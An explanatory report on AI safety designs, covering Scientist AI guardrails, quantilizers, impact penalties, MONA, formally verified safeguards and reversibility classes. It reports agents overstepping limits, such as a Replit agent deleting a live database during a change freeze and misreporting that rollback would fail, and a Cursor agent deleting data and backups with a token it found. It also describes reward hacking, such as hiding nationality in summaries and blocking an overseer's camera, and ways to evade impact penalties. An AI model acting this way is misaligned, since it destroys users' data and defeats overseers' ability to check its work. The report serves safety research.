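Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for a non-agentic predictor. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and "affordances" (ways of acting on the world). A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have no goals and almost no affordances, since it can only state probabilities.

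The system has a world model, which generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to work out the probability of an answer to a question. Bayes' rule weights each theory by multiplying how plausible it was beforehand by how well it predicts the data. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so simpler theories start out more plausible.

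Suppose an agent at a chemical plant wants to open a valve after some odd pressure readings. One theory is that the gauge is faulty. The other is that a pipe has a blockage, which takes three more bits to describe and so starts with one-eighth of the weight. But the blockage predicts the readings four times as well. The final weights are 8 to 4, or two-thirds for the faulty gauge and one-third for the blockage. If opening the valve has a 1% chance of causing an accident with a faulty gauge and a 40% chance with a blockage, the overall probability is:

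(2/3 × 1%) + (1/3 × 40%) = 14%

A system that adopted only the more likely theory would report 1%. Much of the safety argument for Scientist AI depends on this difference, because ordinary training often lets a model adopt one explanation when several fit the data.

Nobody can list every theory about a real chemical plant, so a neural network has to approximate the calculation. The world model can generate as many training cases as the developers have the computing power to run, including rare accidents. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large network. With more computing, the network's answers should get closer to the correct probabilities. However, the world model may never produce the right theory, and training the network on wrong theories won't fix that. They suggest giving the world model all existing scientific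 theories as a starting point.

Scientist AI also treats text differently than a chatbot does. If a thousand websites carry the claim that a certain berry is safe to eat, a model that learns to imitate text will tend to repeat it. Scientist AI would record only that the claim appears there, then weigh possible causes, such as the berry being safe or the websites' writers copying one another. The same method should let the system study liars and schemers without learning to imitate them.

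### Measures against hidden goals

The designers want to avoid giving the system goals and to prevent it from developing them by accident. They would train the system on a fixed collection of data and never reward it for anything that happens in the world. It would have no memory from one question to the next, so it couldn't carry out a plan over several weeks unless somebody fed its earlier answers back to it. Users could also ask it to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, which is the idea behind the counterfactual oracle.

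Each question should also have only one correct answer, because otherwise the system could choose among equally correct answers the one whose effects it prefers. A question that assumes something impossible has no single correct answer, since the formula for the probability divides zero by zero and any answer satisfies it. The system is supposed to reject such questions.

The preference for simple theories should count against any theory that contains a hidden agenda, because the agenda takes extra instructions to describe. Ten extra bits of instructions would reduce a theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues also expect the agenda to worsen the theory's predictions, though they say this threat needs more research.

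This last argument applies to the theories, which people can read, but less to the inference machine, a neural network whose workings are about as hard to read as any other's. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same project, concedes that something inside the network could in principle pursue a goal while the system gave sensible explanations. The paper argues that it would have to make many coordinated errors to do serious harm, and that training penalises errors.

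### A guardrail for agents

Scientist AI could help researchers choose experiments, but its first use would probably be as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action would break at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit.

Suppose the rule is "do not harm customers" and an agent at a photo-storage company is about to delete 5,000 inactive accounts. The deletion is fine if "harm" means injury, but not if it includes losing the only pictures of somebody's late mother. One plausible objection is enough for the guardrail to block the deletion, even if it is unclear which reading is right.

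The allowed chance of serious harm per action has to be very low if agents take many actions. If a company blocks only actions with more than a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and its agents take 10,000 actions a day, the guardrail could allow up to ten expected serious harms a day (10,000 × 0.001).

| Highest risk allowed per action | Most harm to expect from 10,000 actions a day |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
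| 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 10 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 every 1,000 days |

These are upper limits, and most actions, such as renaming a file, carry far less risk. If only 100 of the 10,000 actions came close to the 0.1% limit and the rest were practically harmless, the company could expect about one harm every ten days. It could lower the limit, but then the guardrail would block more useful work and its risk estimates would become very hard to check. Somebody would have to observe tens of millions of actions with an estimated risk of one in 10 million to find out whether they are that safe.

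The 2026 paper recognises that many individually acceptable outputs can add up to an unacceptable risk. It mentions a risk budget as one option. With a budget of 0.01 expected harms a day, ten actions that each carried a 0.1% risk of harm would use up the day's budget, and the guardrail would then have to block everything except actions with practically no risk. The paper leaves the details to future work.

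They also assume that blocking an output is the cautious choice. This is true when the output would delete photographs, but not when it would adjust a ventilator, because doing nothing could kill the patient. A guardrail for a ventilator needs a safe alternative to switch to.

A more basic requirement, according to the 2025 paper, is that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Otherwise an agent might find a harmful action that the guardrail couldn't recognise. Developers would therefore need a Scientist AI roughly as good as the best models in the world to guard the best agents.

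### The formal safety case

The 2026 paper gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. In the paper, a predictor is dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

The argument relies on a rule called consequence invariance, under which training can't favour a predictor because of what happens after people use it. Suppose a bank has two versions of a forecasting model that explain past data equally well. It tries out both, and one version's gloomy forecasts cause a panic that makes them come true. Under this rule, the bank can't choose that version for its apparent accuracy, but it can still use the panic as training data for a later model.

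The main theorem can be written as:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Predictors are grouped by how large their training error is. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, and the difficult part is showing that C and R are small. The paper argues that C is small because training does not favor dangerous predictors if it never rewards consequences. It argues that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 important messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

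That figure, like the earlier calculation about layers of containment, assumes that errors are independent. A guardrail that had never learned to recognise emotional dependence might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. According to the paper, the number is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the example gives little reason to think that R is tiny.

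R is also hard to measure. An untrained network almost never predicts well, so researchers can't generate random networks and count the dangerous ones among the good predictors. The paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. It suggests searching for dangerous predictors, which could show that an estimate of R was too low but couldn't prove that R was small.

The safety case doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, misuse of an honest predictor, or agents built on top of it. It specifies what the system for separating facts from claims has to achieve, but doesn't give a finished method.

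### LawZero's progress by late 2026

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero began with $40 million from donors. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals.

In July, LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what its final product would be (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Its immediate aim was a guardrail that companies could add to existing models. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the project (LawZero, 2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, published in November.

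LawZero has published designs and arguments for Scientist AI, but its research page in late November listed no test of a working version. The experiment listed there used ordinary language models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model to identify that sentence. The models could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. With some examples to learn from, they could also distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers sometimes use in training. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training, which would be a problem if it behaved differently afterwards.

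This is relevant to LawZero's plans because the 2025 paper proposed making the first guardrails by adapting existing language models, and training a full Scientist AI from scratch only later. An adapted model has already learned to imitate people, so the arguments about hidden goals don't fully apply to it. A successful demonstration in 2027 might therefore show that the guardrail is useful without showing that Scientist AI works.

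LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) overstates the evidence in claiming that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The paper argues that the two support each other under its assumptions, but those assumptions still need to be tested.

### Whether tools become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs are unlikely to remain tools because people will turn them into agents, which perform better.

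Gwern's first reason is that agents are better at getting things done. If an AI proposed 10,000 actions a day and a person spent 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals would take 83 hours, which is more than ten people could do in eight-hour shifts. On a small scale, computer administrators already let programs act without approval. They write a program that reports which disks are full, find that its reports are reliable, and then let it delete old files by itself. Companies also sharply increased their use of AI agents in 2025, as Gwern's argument would predict.

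The kind of software that turns a chatbot into an agent would also work on Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask it what to do next, carry out the answer and report the result. They propose using a second Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, but say that laws are needed as well as technical measures.

This first reason is weaker when the work depends on slow physical tests, as in Luuk's drug example, because an agent that saved a few minutes of human reading would hardly shorten it. Rules or customers might also favour tools in some markets, although competition between developers favours agents.

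Gwern's second reason is that agency improves thinking as well as acting. An AI that can choose which data to study, which calculation to try next and when to look something up should learn faster than one that processes whatever it receives. There is good evidence for part of this. In 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model called o1 to reason through problems before answering. On a mathematics contest for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

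But o1 still only answered questions. Choosing the next step in a calculation is different from sending an email, so a developer can train a model this way and still sell it as a tool or an oracle. The result is harder to reconcile with Scientist AI, whose designers want to avoid reinforcement learning because they regard it as one of the main sources of hidden goals.

Their alternative is to choose experiments by how much they would reduce uncertainty. A blood test, for example, can help decide between two theories of a disease only if they predict different results. The system would calculate which experiment is likely to be most informative, and people would carry it out. This shows that research doesn't strictly require an agent, but not that the method would work as well as reinforcement learning. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the underlying techniques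 only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

A guardrail seems to avoid Gwern's argument, because it works alongside agents and becomes more useful as they spread. However, it has to be at least as capable as the agents it checks, and if agency improves thinking, a guardrail without agency may fall behind them. Its job is sometimes easier than the agent's, since recognising that a command would erase a hospital's records takes less skill than writing the hospital's software. But finding a flaw that an agent has hidden in that software could be as hard as writing the software.

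## Designs that limit how far a system pursues its goal

Tools and oracles leave the acting to people. When people want an agent, its designers can limit how hard it pursues its goal. Suppose a call centre tells an AI to make its calls shorter. An AI that pursued this goal as hard as it could would hang up on customers after ten seconds. One that made only a modest effort would have each customer's details ready, cutting the average call from ten minutes to eight.

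Hanging up gets the best score because the goal is slightly wrong. The company wants to solve problems quickly, but it measures only the length of calls. When call-centre staff act as they normally do, shorter calls usually mean better service. This stops being true at the extremes, where a powerful search for the best score tends to end up.

Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designer would not want. In an early example, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, up to coordinated cyberattacks, but that the evidence is mixed on whether they cheat more often.

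The point at which more effort starts to do harm can show up during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model, an AI that rates replies in place of a person. The chatbot's results on a separate test improved at first and then declined, while the reward model's score kept rising. The chatbot raised that score partly by asking several questions at once. Stopping early would have helped, but the researchers could tell when to stop only from the separate test.

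Setting a modest target isn't enough either. If the call centre asks for an average below eight minutes, hanging up still meets the target.

### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantilizer while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a range of ordinary actions, each with the probability that a person would take it.
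2. Rank the actions by how well they score on the goal.
3. Keep the best fraction, q, and discard the rest.
4. Choose at random from those that remain, in proportion to their original probabilities.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would crash the market if that made the most money. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would pick at random from the most profitable tenth of the plans that human traders might use.

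This puts a limit on the expected harm. Let p(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and let c(a) be its cost, which the goal leaves out and which is never below zero. The expected cost of ordinary behaviour is the sum over all actions:

C = Σ p(a) × c(a)

The actions that remain after step 3 have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to bring the total back to 1. An action's new probability is therefore p(a)/q if it made the cut and zero if it didn't. In neither case is it more than p(a)/q, which means that:

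expected cost ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] × c(a) = C/q

Suppose one human trading plan in a million causes a crash that costs £10 billion. The expected cost of an ordinary plan is then £10,000, and with q = 0.1 the quantilizer's expected cost is at most £100,000. The maximiser's expected cost would be £10 billion if the most profitable plan caused a crash. The bound holds even if the designers have never thought about crashes, because none of the four steps uses the cost.

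Developers can put a similar bound on a language model by having it draft ten replies and keeping the highest-scoring one. No reply can then be more than ten times as likely as it would be if the model drafted only one.

A smaller q gives better plans but a weaker bound. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer picks from the best thousandth of plans, and its expected cost could reach £10 million. This makes the design unsuitable for very original work. If only one research plan in a billion would lead to a cure for a disease, q must be around a billionth for the quantilizer to be likely to find it, and the bound is then a billion times the ordinary cost.

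The bound is also of little use if ordinary behaviour is unsafe. Suppose one trading plan in 20 involves spreading a false rumour. With q = 0.1, up to half of the quantilizer's plans could involve one, and the share may be close to half if rumours are profitable.

Repeated choices are a subtler problem. If a disaster takes nine steps, and a person would take each step one time in ten, people would complete all nine only once in a billion attempts (0.1 to the power of 9). But a quantilizer that picks each step separately from the top tenth of options will take all nine every time if the harmful step makes up that top tenth at each stage. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but it requires a good model of the plans people would make. The bound also assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it, which may be false if 10,000 copies of the AI sell the same shares at once.

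David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the main questions about quantilizers were how to build one in practice and how well it would work. He wanted somebody to try it.

### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty lets a system pursue its goal but takes away points for changing the world along the way. It is hard to define what counts as a large change. If the penalty measured physical changes, making a cup of tea, which moves trillions of trillions of molecules, would lose the system more points than deleting a hospital's records, which alters a few tiny spots on a disk.

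Alexander Turner and co-authors proposed a measure called attainable utility preservation in 2019. It looks at how much an action changes what the system could go on to achieve. The designers choose some extra goals, which can be random, and compare the system's ability to reach them after the action with its ability after doing nothing:

score = task reward − λ × average change in ability to reach the extra goals

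The number λ sets the weight of the penalty for changing a system's ability to achieve a set of extra goals. Suppose a cleaning robot can take a short route worth 10 points, which would smash a vase, or a long route worth 9. One extra goal is to put the vase on a shelf, and smashing it reduces the robot's ability to do so from 10 to 0. The other is to reach the door, which the robot can do equally well either way. The average change is 5, so with λ = 0.5 the short route scores 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. The long route changes neither ability and scores 9, so the robot takes it, even though its designers gave it no specific rule about vases.

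The penalty applies to gains in a system's ability to reach goals as well as losses. A robot that took its owner's credit card would incur a penalty because it could then reach many more goals. The penalty could therefore discourage an AI from gathering the resources it would need to escape human control.

Turner and colleagues first tested the method in small grid worlds. In 2020 they moved to larger ones based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With one random extra goal, their agents completed their tasks and avoided many side effects. These worlds are far simpler than an office where an agent can send email.

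A system can also do harm and still have a low penalty, because the penalty measures the system's own abilities rather than people's welfare. A robot that reads its owner's diary aloud to the neighbours can do everything afterwards that it could do before, so its penalty is almost zero. Stuart Armstrong, who helped design the counterfactual oracle, pointed out that a system could also evade the measure deliberately. It could build a second machine to carry out its plans, and have that machine restrain it so that its own abilities seemed not to have grown.

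The penalty's weight, λ, is also hard to set. The robot does nothing if λ is too high and smashes the vase if it is too low. Turner and co-authors suggest starting with a high λ and reducing it until the system becomes useful. That order is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the first useful setting is safe.

### Short horizons and approval

Designers can also limit how far ahead an agent is rewarded for planning during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task reinforces every step that led to it, including any early step that made later cheating possible.

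Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed that connection. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the team developed it at Google DeepMind. The agent learns from each step separately and tries to maximise:

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful a step will be later, made without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. The overseer doesn't have to recognise cheating, because a step that only helps with later cheating gets no extra reward.

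The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both methods the same feedback.

| Task | Way to cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests that are too easy | High score on its own tests, poor results on hidden ones | Lower score on its own tests, better results on hidden ones |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the summary | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on it |
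| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | Block the camera and push in two | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

The loan task shows the benefit of not relying on catching the agent. The researchers invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second AI penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries and found almost none. But the agent with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. In one case, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply.

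Approval must be based on judging the step itself, not on observing its result. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The chatbot that learned to ask several questions at once was also cheating within single steps, since its main training scored one reply at a time. Lindner, who worked on MONA, suggests choosing the longest step in which the model couldn't do catastrophic or irreversible harm, which might be very short for an agent that is good at hacking.

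The method can also rule out good ideas. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues expected MONA to reduce performance somewhat. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, when people could still detect and correct most of those systems' cheating.

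The evidence is encouraging but comes from small experiments. The two language tasks had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fairly small model even then. For the programming task, the researchers had to tell the model to program badly so that it had something to learn. Lindner told AXRP that the team had hoped for much more realistic demonstrations, but that the agents available when they started were too weak to train on them.

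The main follow-up, Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), returned to the camera task on an even smaller scale. In the original data, agents cheated in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training. With MONA they never cheated, and they completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve, as a real overseer would. The best version never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they may have learned too little to do the task or to cheat. There seems to be no published test of MONA on a larger model.

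### Designs with a mathematical guarantee

Random choice, penalties and short horizons are meant to make extreme behaviour less likely. David Dalrymple and co-authors set a higher standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which calls for mathematical evidence that a system stays within set limits. In their approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

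For example, an AI might control the pump for a 1,000-litre water tank. The world model is that the pump adds at most 5 litres a minute and no other water gets in. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Engineers put a rule between the AI and the pump that lets the pump run for the next minute only if the tank holds 995 litres or less. If the tank isn't overflowing now, it can't be overflowing a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that. This proof doesn't depend on the AI, which can be a neural network that nobody understands and can pursue its goal as hard as it likes.

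The proof fails if the world model is wrong, for example if it doesn't account for rain getting in through a broken lid. The specification may also be incomplete. The tank could run dry during a fire without breaking the rule, so the engineers would also need to require a minimum level.

Finding a proof by hand is hopeless for something like a national power grid. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann hopes that AI can find the proofs and a small, trusted program can check them. Proofs have already worked for some important software. In an American military research programme, attackers failed to break the formally verified parts of real systems, including a helicopter.

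The method is much harder to apply to a general assistant. Nobody has a mathematical model of how a lonely customer will respond to advice, or a formula for what counts as harming that customer. The researchers who met in Singapore in 2026 concluded that current methods aren't yet practical for frontier systems and can't give strong assurances about how those systems will behave. A Scientist AI guardrail is less demanding because it estimates the probability of harm instead of proving a limit. The Singapore group also includes proofs about containment measures and AI-written code in this line of research. These are more manageable targets than the model itself.

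### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was supposed to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check other systems against mathematical safety requirements, and to show that it worked in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

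The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, it cancelled an £18 million award for a team that would have developed the necessary machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

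ARIA then dropped the next funding round for physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, which had disproved the idea that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available. By May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

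By early December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles. A separate team will attack each finished system. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as one application.

The programme now mostly uses AI to make other software safer, rather than proving that AI systems themselves are safe. This could still help with containment, because a verified firewall or sandbox should have fewer flaws for an AI to exploit. But the programme has largely not tested its original idea, that a gatekeeper could control a powerful general system.

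### Design limits as claims

Most AI systems will have no complete proof of safety, so their developers need another way to show that a design limit works. They can use a safety case, which states the limit as a claim that evidence could disprove. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three elements of a safety case: a claim that is either true or false, evidence, and an argument that connects them.

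The main claim about the stock-trading quantilizer might be that it is at most ten times as likely as a human trader to choose a plan that crashes the market. The argument for it is the proof of the 1/q bound, which relies on several smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI chooses from the best tenth of plans | Inspection of the code and settings | Somebody has changed q to 0.001 |
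| Its starting plans resemble those of human traders | Comparison with trading records | It often starts with plans no trader would use |
| It chooses whole plans | Logs of its decisions | It chooses each trade separately |
| A plan is no more dangerous when the AI carries it out | Trials with small sums | Many copies trading together move prices |

A regulator who doubts the main claim can then check a particular setting or log instead of arguing about whether the AI is safe in general.

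Other safety cases rely on the claim that the model is unable to do something dangerous. A single success disproves the claim that a model can never write a working cyberattack, while a claim about how often it succeeds needs statistics. If a model fails all n independent tests, its true success rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a success. The tests also have to resemble real use, and the model mustn't be hiding its ability. The Singapore group warns that models can now often distinguish tests from real use.

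Even a well-supported claim about a model's abilities can become false later. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and that customers may have no control over a supplier's updates. A hospital whose safety case assumes that its AI can't write software would need to test the AI again after each update and whenever staff gave it new tools.

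A safety case should state in advance which findings would stop the work. If OpenAI's evaluations had depended on a written claim that its agents couldn't reach the internet, the forbidden access its staff noticed in May would have disproved that claim weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

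## Restoring data and undoing an AI's actions

When design limits fail and an agent does damage, people may still be able to repair the damage. A backup is a stored copy of data, software or a model from which people can restore an earlier state. A rollback returns a whole system to an earlier saved state, while an undo reverses one action and leaves everything else unchanged. A compensating action, such as a refund, makes up for an earlier action without reversing it.

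### A file, an email and a payment

Suppose an AI agent works for a plumbing firm. At 11 a.m. it deletes a file of quotes, emails one customer's bill to another customer, and pays £900 to the wrong supplier.

| Remedy | Deleted quotes | Email to the wrong customer | £900 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore last night's backup of the firm's files | Recovers the quotes, except this morning's changes | No effect on the customer's copy | No effect on the money |
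| Roll the firm's computer back to 9 a.m. | Recovers the quotes, but erases other work done since 9 | Erases the firm's record of sending it | Erases the firm's record of paying |
| Undo | Takes the file out of the recycle bin | Works only if the email is still waiting to go out | Works only if the bank hasn't sent the money |
| Compensate | Somebody writes the quotes again | The firm apologises and asks the customer to delete it | The supplier sends the money back, perhaps weeks later |

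The rollback could make matters worse. The bank still has a record of the payment but the firm's computer doesn't, so the agent may pay again. As for the email, Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that a recipient can't unread a message.

Many of these remedies work only if somebody prepared for them, because otherwise there may be nothing left to restore. Vanlightly recommends borrowing methods from databases, such as a journal that records each operation before it happens or storage that keeps every old version of a file.

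### Agents that destroyed company data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, Fortune (2025) reported. It then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. Replit responded by separating its customers' test databases from their live ones and improving its rollback system.

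Vanlightly describes another case from around the same time. Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder and failed to detect that the command hadn't worked. It then moved a user's files, one by one, to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. The agent couldn't reverse this because it was still acting as if the files were there. Vanlightly argues that recovery may have to rely on people or separate systems, since the confusion that causes an agent's mistake can also spoil its attempt to repair the damage.

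In two cases in 2026, the backups were lost along with the data. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes using Anthropic's Claude Code in February to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. To save $5 to $10 a month, he put the site in the same setup as a platform for online courses, against the agent's advice. He had also changed computers and left behind the file that listed his existing systems.

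As a result, the agent created duplicates of systems that already existed. While it was cleaning them up, Grigorev gave it the old file. The agent loaded the file and ran a command that destroyed everything listed in it, including two and a half years of coursework and all the automatic snapshots. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

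Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent ran into a login problem during a routine task in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which the hosting company, Railway, kept in the same volume.

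The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered all the data.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and complains that nothing warned PocketOS that the token could also delete databases. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, replies that narrower tokens were available but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. By either account, the token could do far more than its task required.

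Two later cases are less clear. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series weeks before its release. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage, but the broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

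### Copies the agent cannot delete

Grigorev and PocketOS both lost their own backups because the same permissions covered the data and the backups. Each got the data back because the hosting company had a copy the agent couldn't reach. An agent that can change data should therefore not have permission to change or delete the backups. Otherwise one mistaken command can be a common-cause failure, an event that disables both a system and its backup. Making more copies doesn't solve this, because the same token can delete them all.

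The rule has to cover permissions that an agent might find as well as those it is given, since the PocketOS agent found a token that nobody had given it. The safest arrangement is to keep backups under a separate account, with no password or token for that account on any machine the agent can use.

Immutable and offline copies give stronger protection. An immutable copy is kept in storage that prevents anyone from altering or deleting it before a set date. An offline copy is kept on a disconnected disk or tape. Immutable copies are easy to make automatically every hour, but they depend on the storage software enforcing the rule. They can also cause difficulty when a customer asks a firm to erase her records. An offline copy doesn't depend on such software, but it is only as recent as its last update, so a firm that updates it every Friday could lose a week's work.

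Delaying deletion is a weaker protection. Railway (2026) now keeps a volume for 48 hours after a program sends a request to delete it, as it already did for people using its website. That would probably have saved PocketOS a lot of trouble. But an office that is closed from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday is empty for 62 hours, so a deletion on Friday evening could become permanent before anyone noticed.

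Customers also can't count on the host having a hidden copy. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a database asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot for such cases.

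Even permission to restore a backup can be dangerous. When a customer restores an old backup on Railway, the system removes all newer backups. It keeps the volume that the backup replaces, but an agent that chose the wrong date could still destroy several good backups.

A restoration drill tests whether a backup works by restoring it. Grigorev admits he had never fully tested his. Now a program builds a new database from the latest backup every night, counts the rows in one table and keeps the result as a spare, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. The drill would reveal a missing or unreadable backup, but not incorrect data, because wrong marks don't change the number of rows. A better drill would also compare some entries with another record.

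### Classes of reversibility

An agent's owner can also use reversibility to decide when the agent must ask permission. In November, Waghmare and Sufi proposed five classes of action in *Can You Undo It?* (2026).

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a price list | Act |
| R1, restorable | The user can restore the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
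| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Booking a room with a £10 cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can log in | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a secret to an outsider | Never act without a person's approval |

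An action is R1 only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The same action can belong to different classes. Deleting the plumbing firm's quotes is R1 if the firm has a copy and R4 if the file was the only one. The email to the wrong customer is R4 whether or not the firm has a copy.

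Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help rate 536 agent tools by whether their effects can be undone. They classed 333 as having no effect and 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the original rating for only 75. Nearly all the changes were to a stricter class. The sample included all 31 tools originally rated restorable, but Sufi's review put only two tools in that class. Either the first ratings overstated how much can be undone, or the definitions need to be clearer.

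The researchers also tested what would have happened if a program had used the classes to pause agents in 2,158 recorded runs, with an extra check on actions that could send data out. The program would have paused all 29 of the harmful actions that they could link to an attack, while a simpler rule of pausing before any change would have paused 18. The program would have caught the other 11 because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have paused for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. The extra protection therefore added few interruptions, but the classes didn't reduce them. No agent ran with the program in place, so its effect on real harm is unknown.

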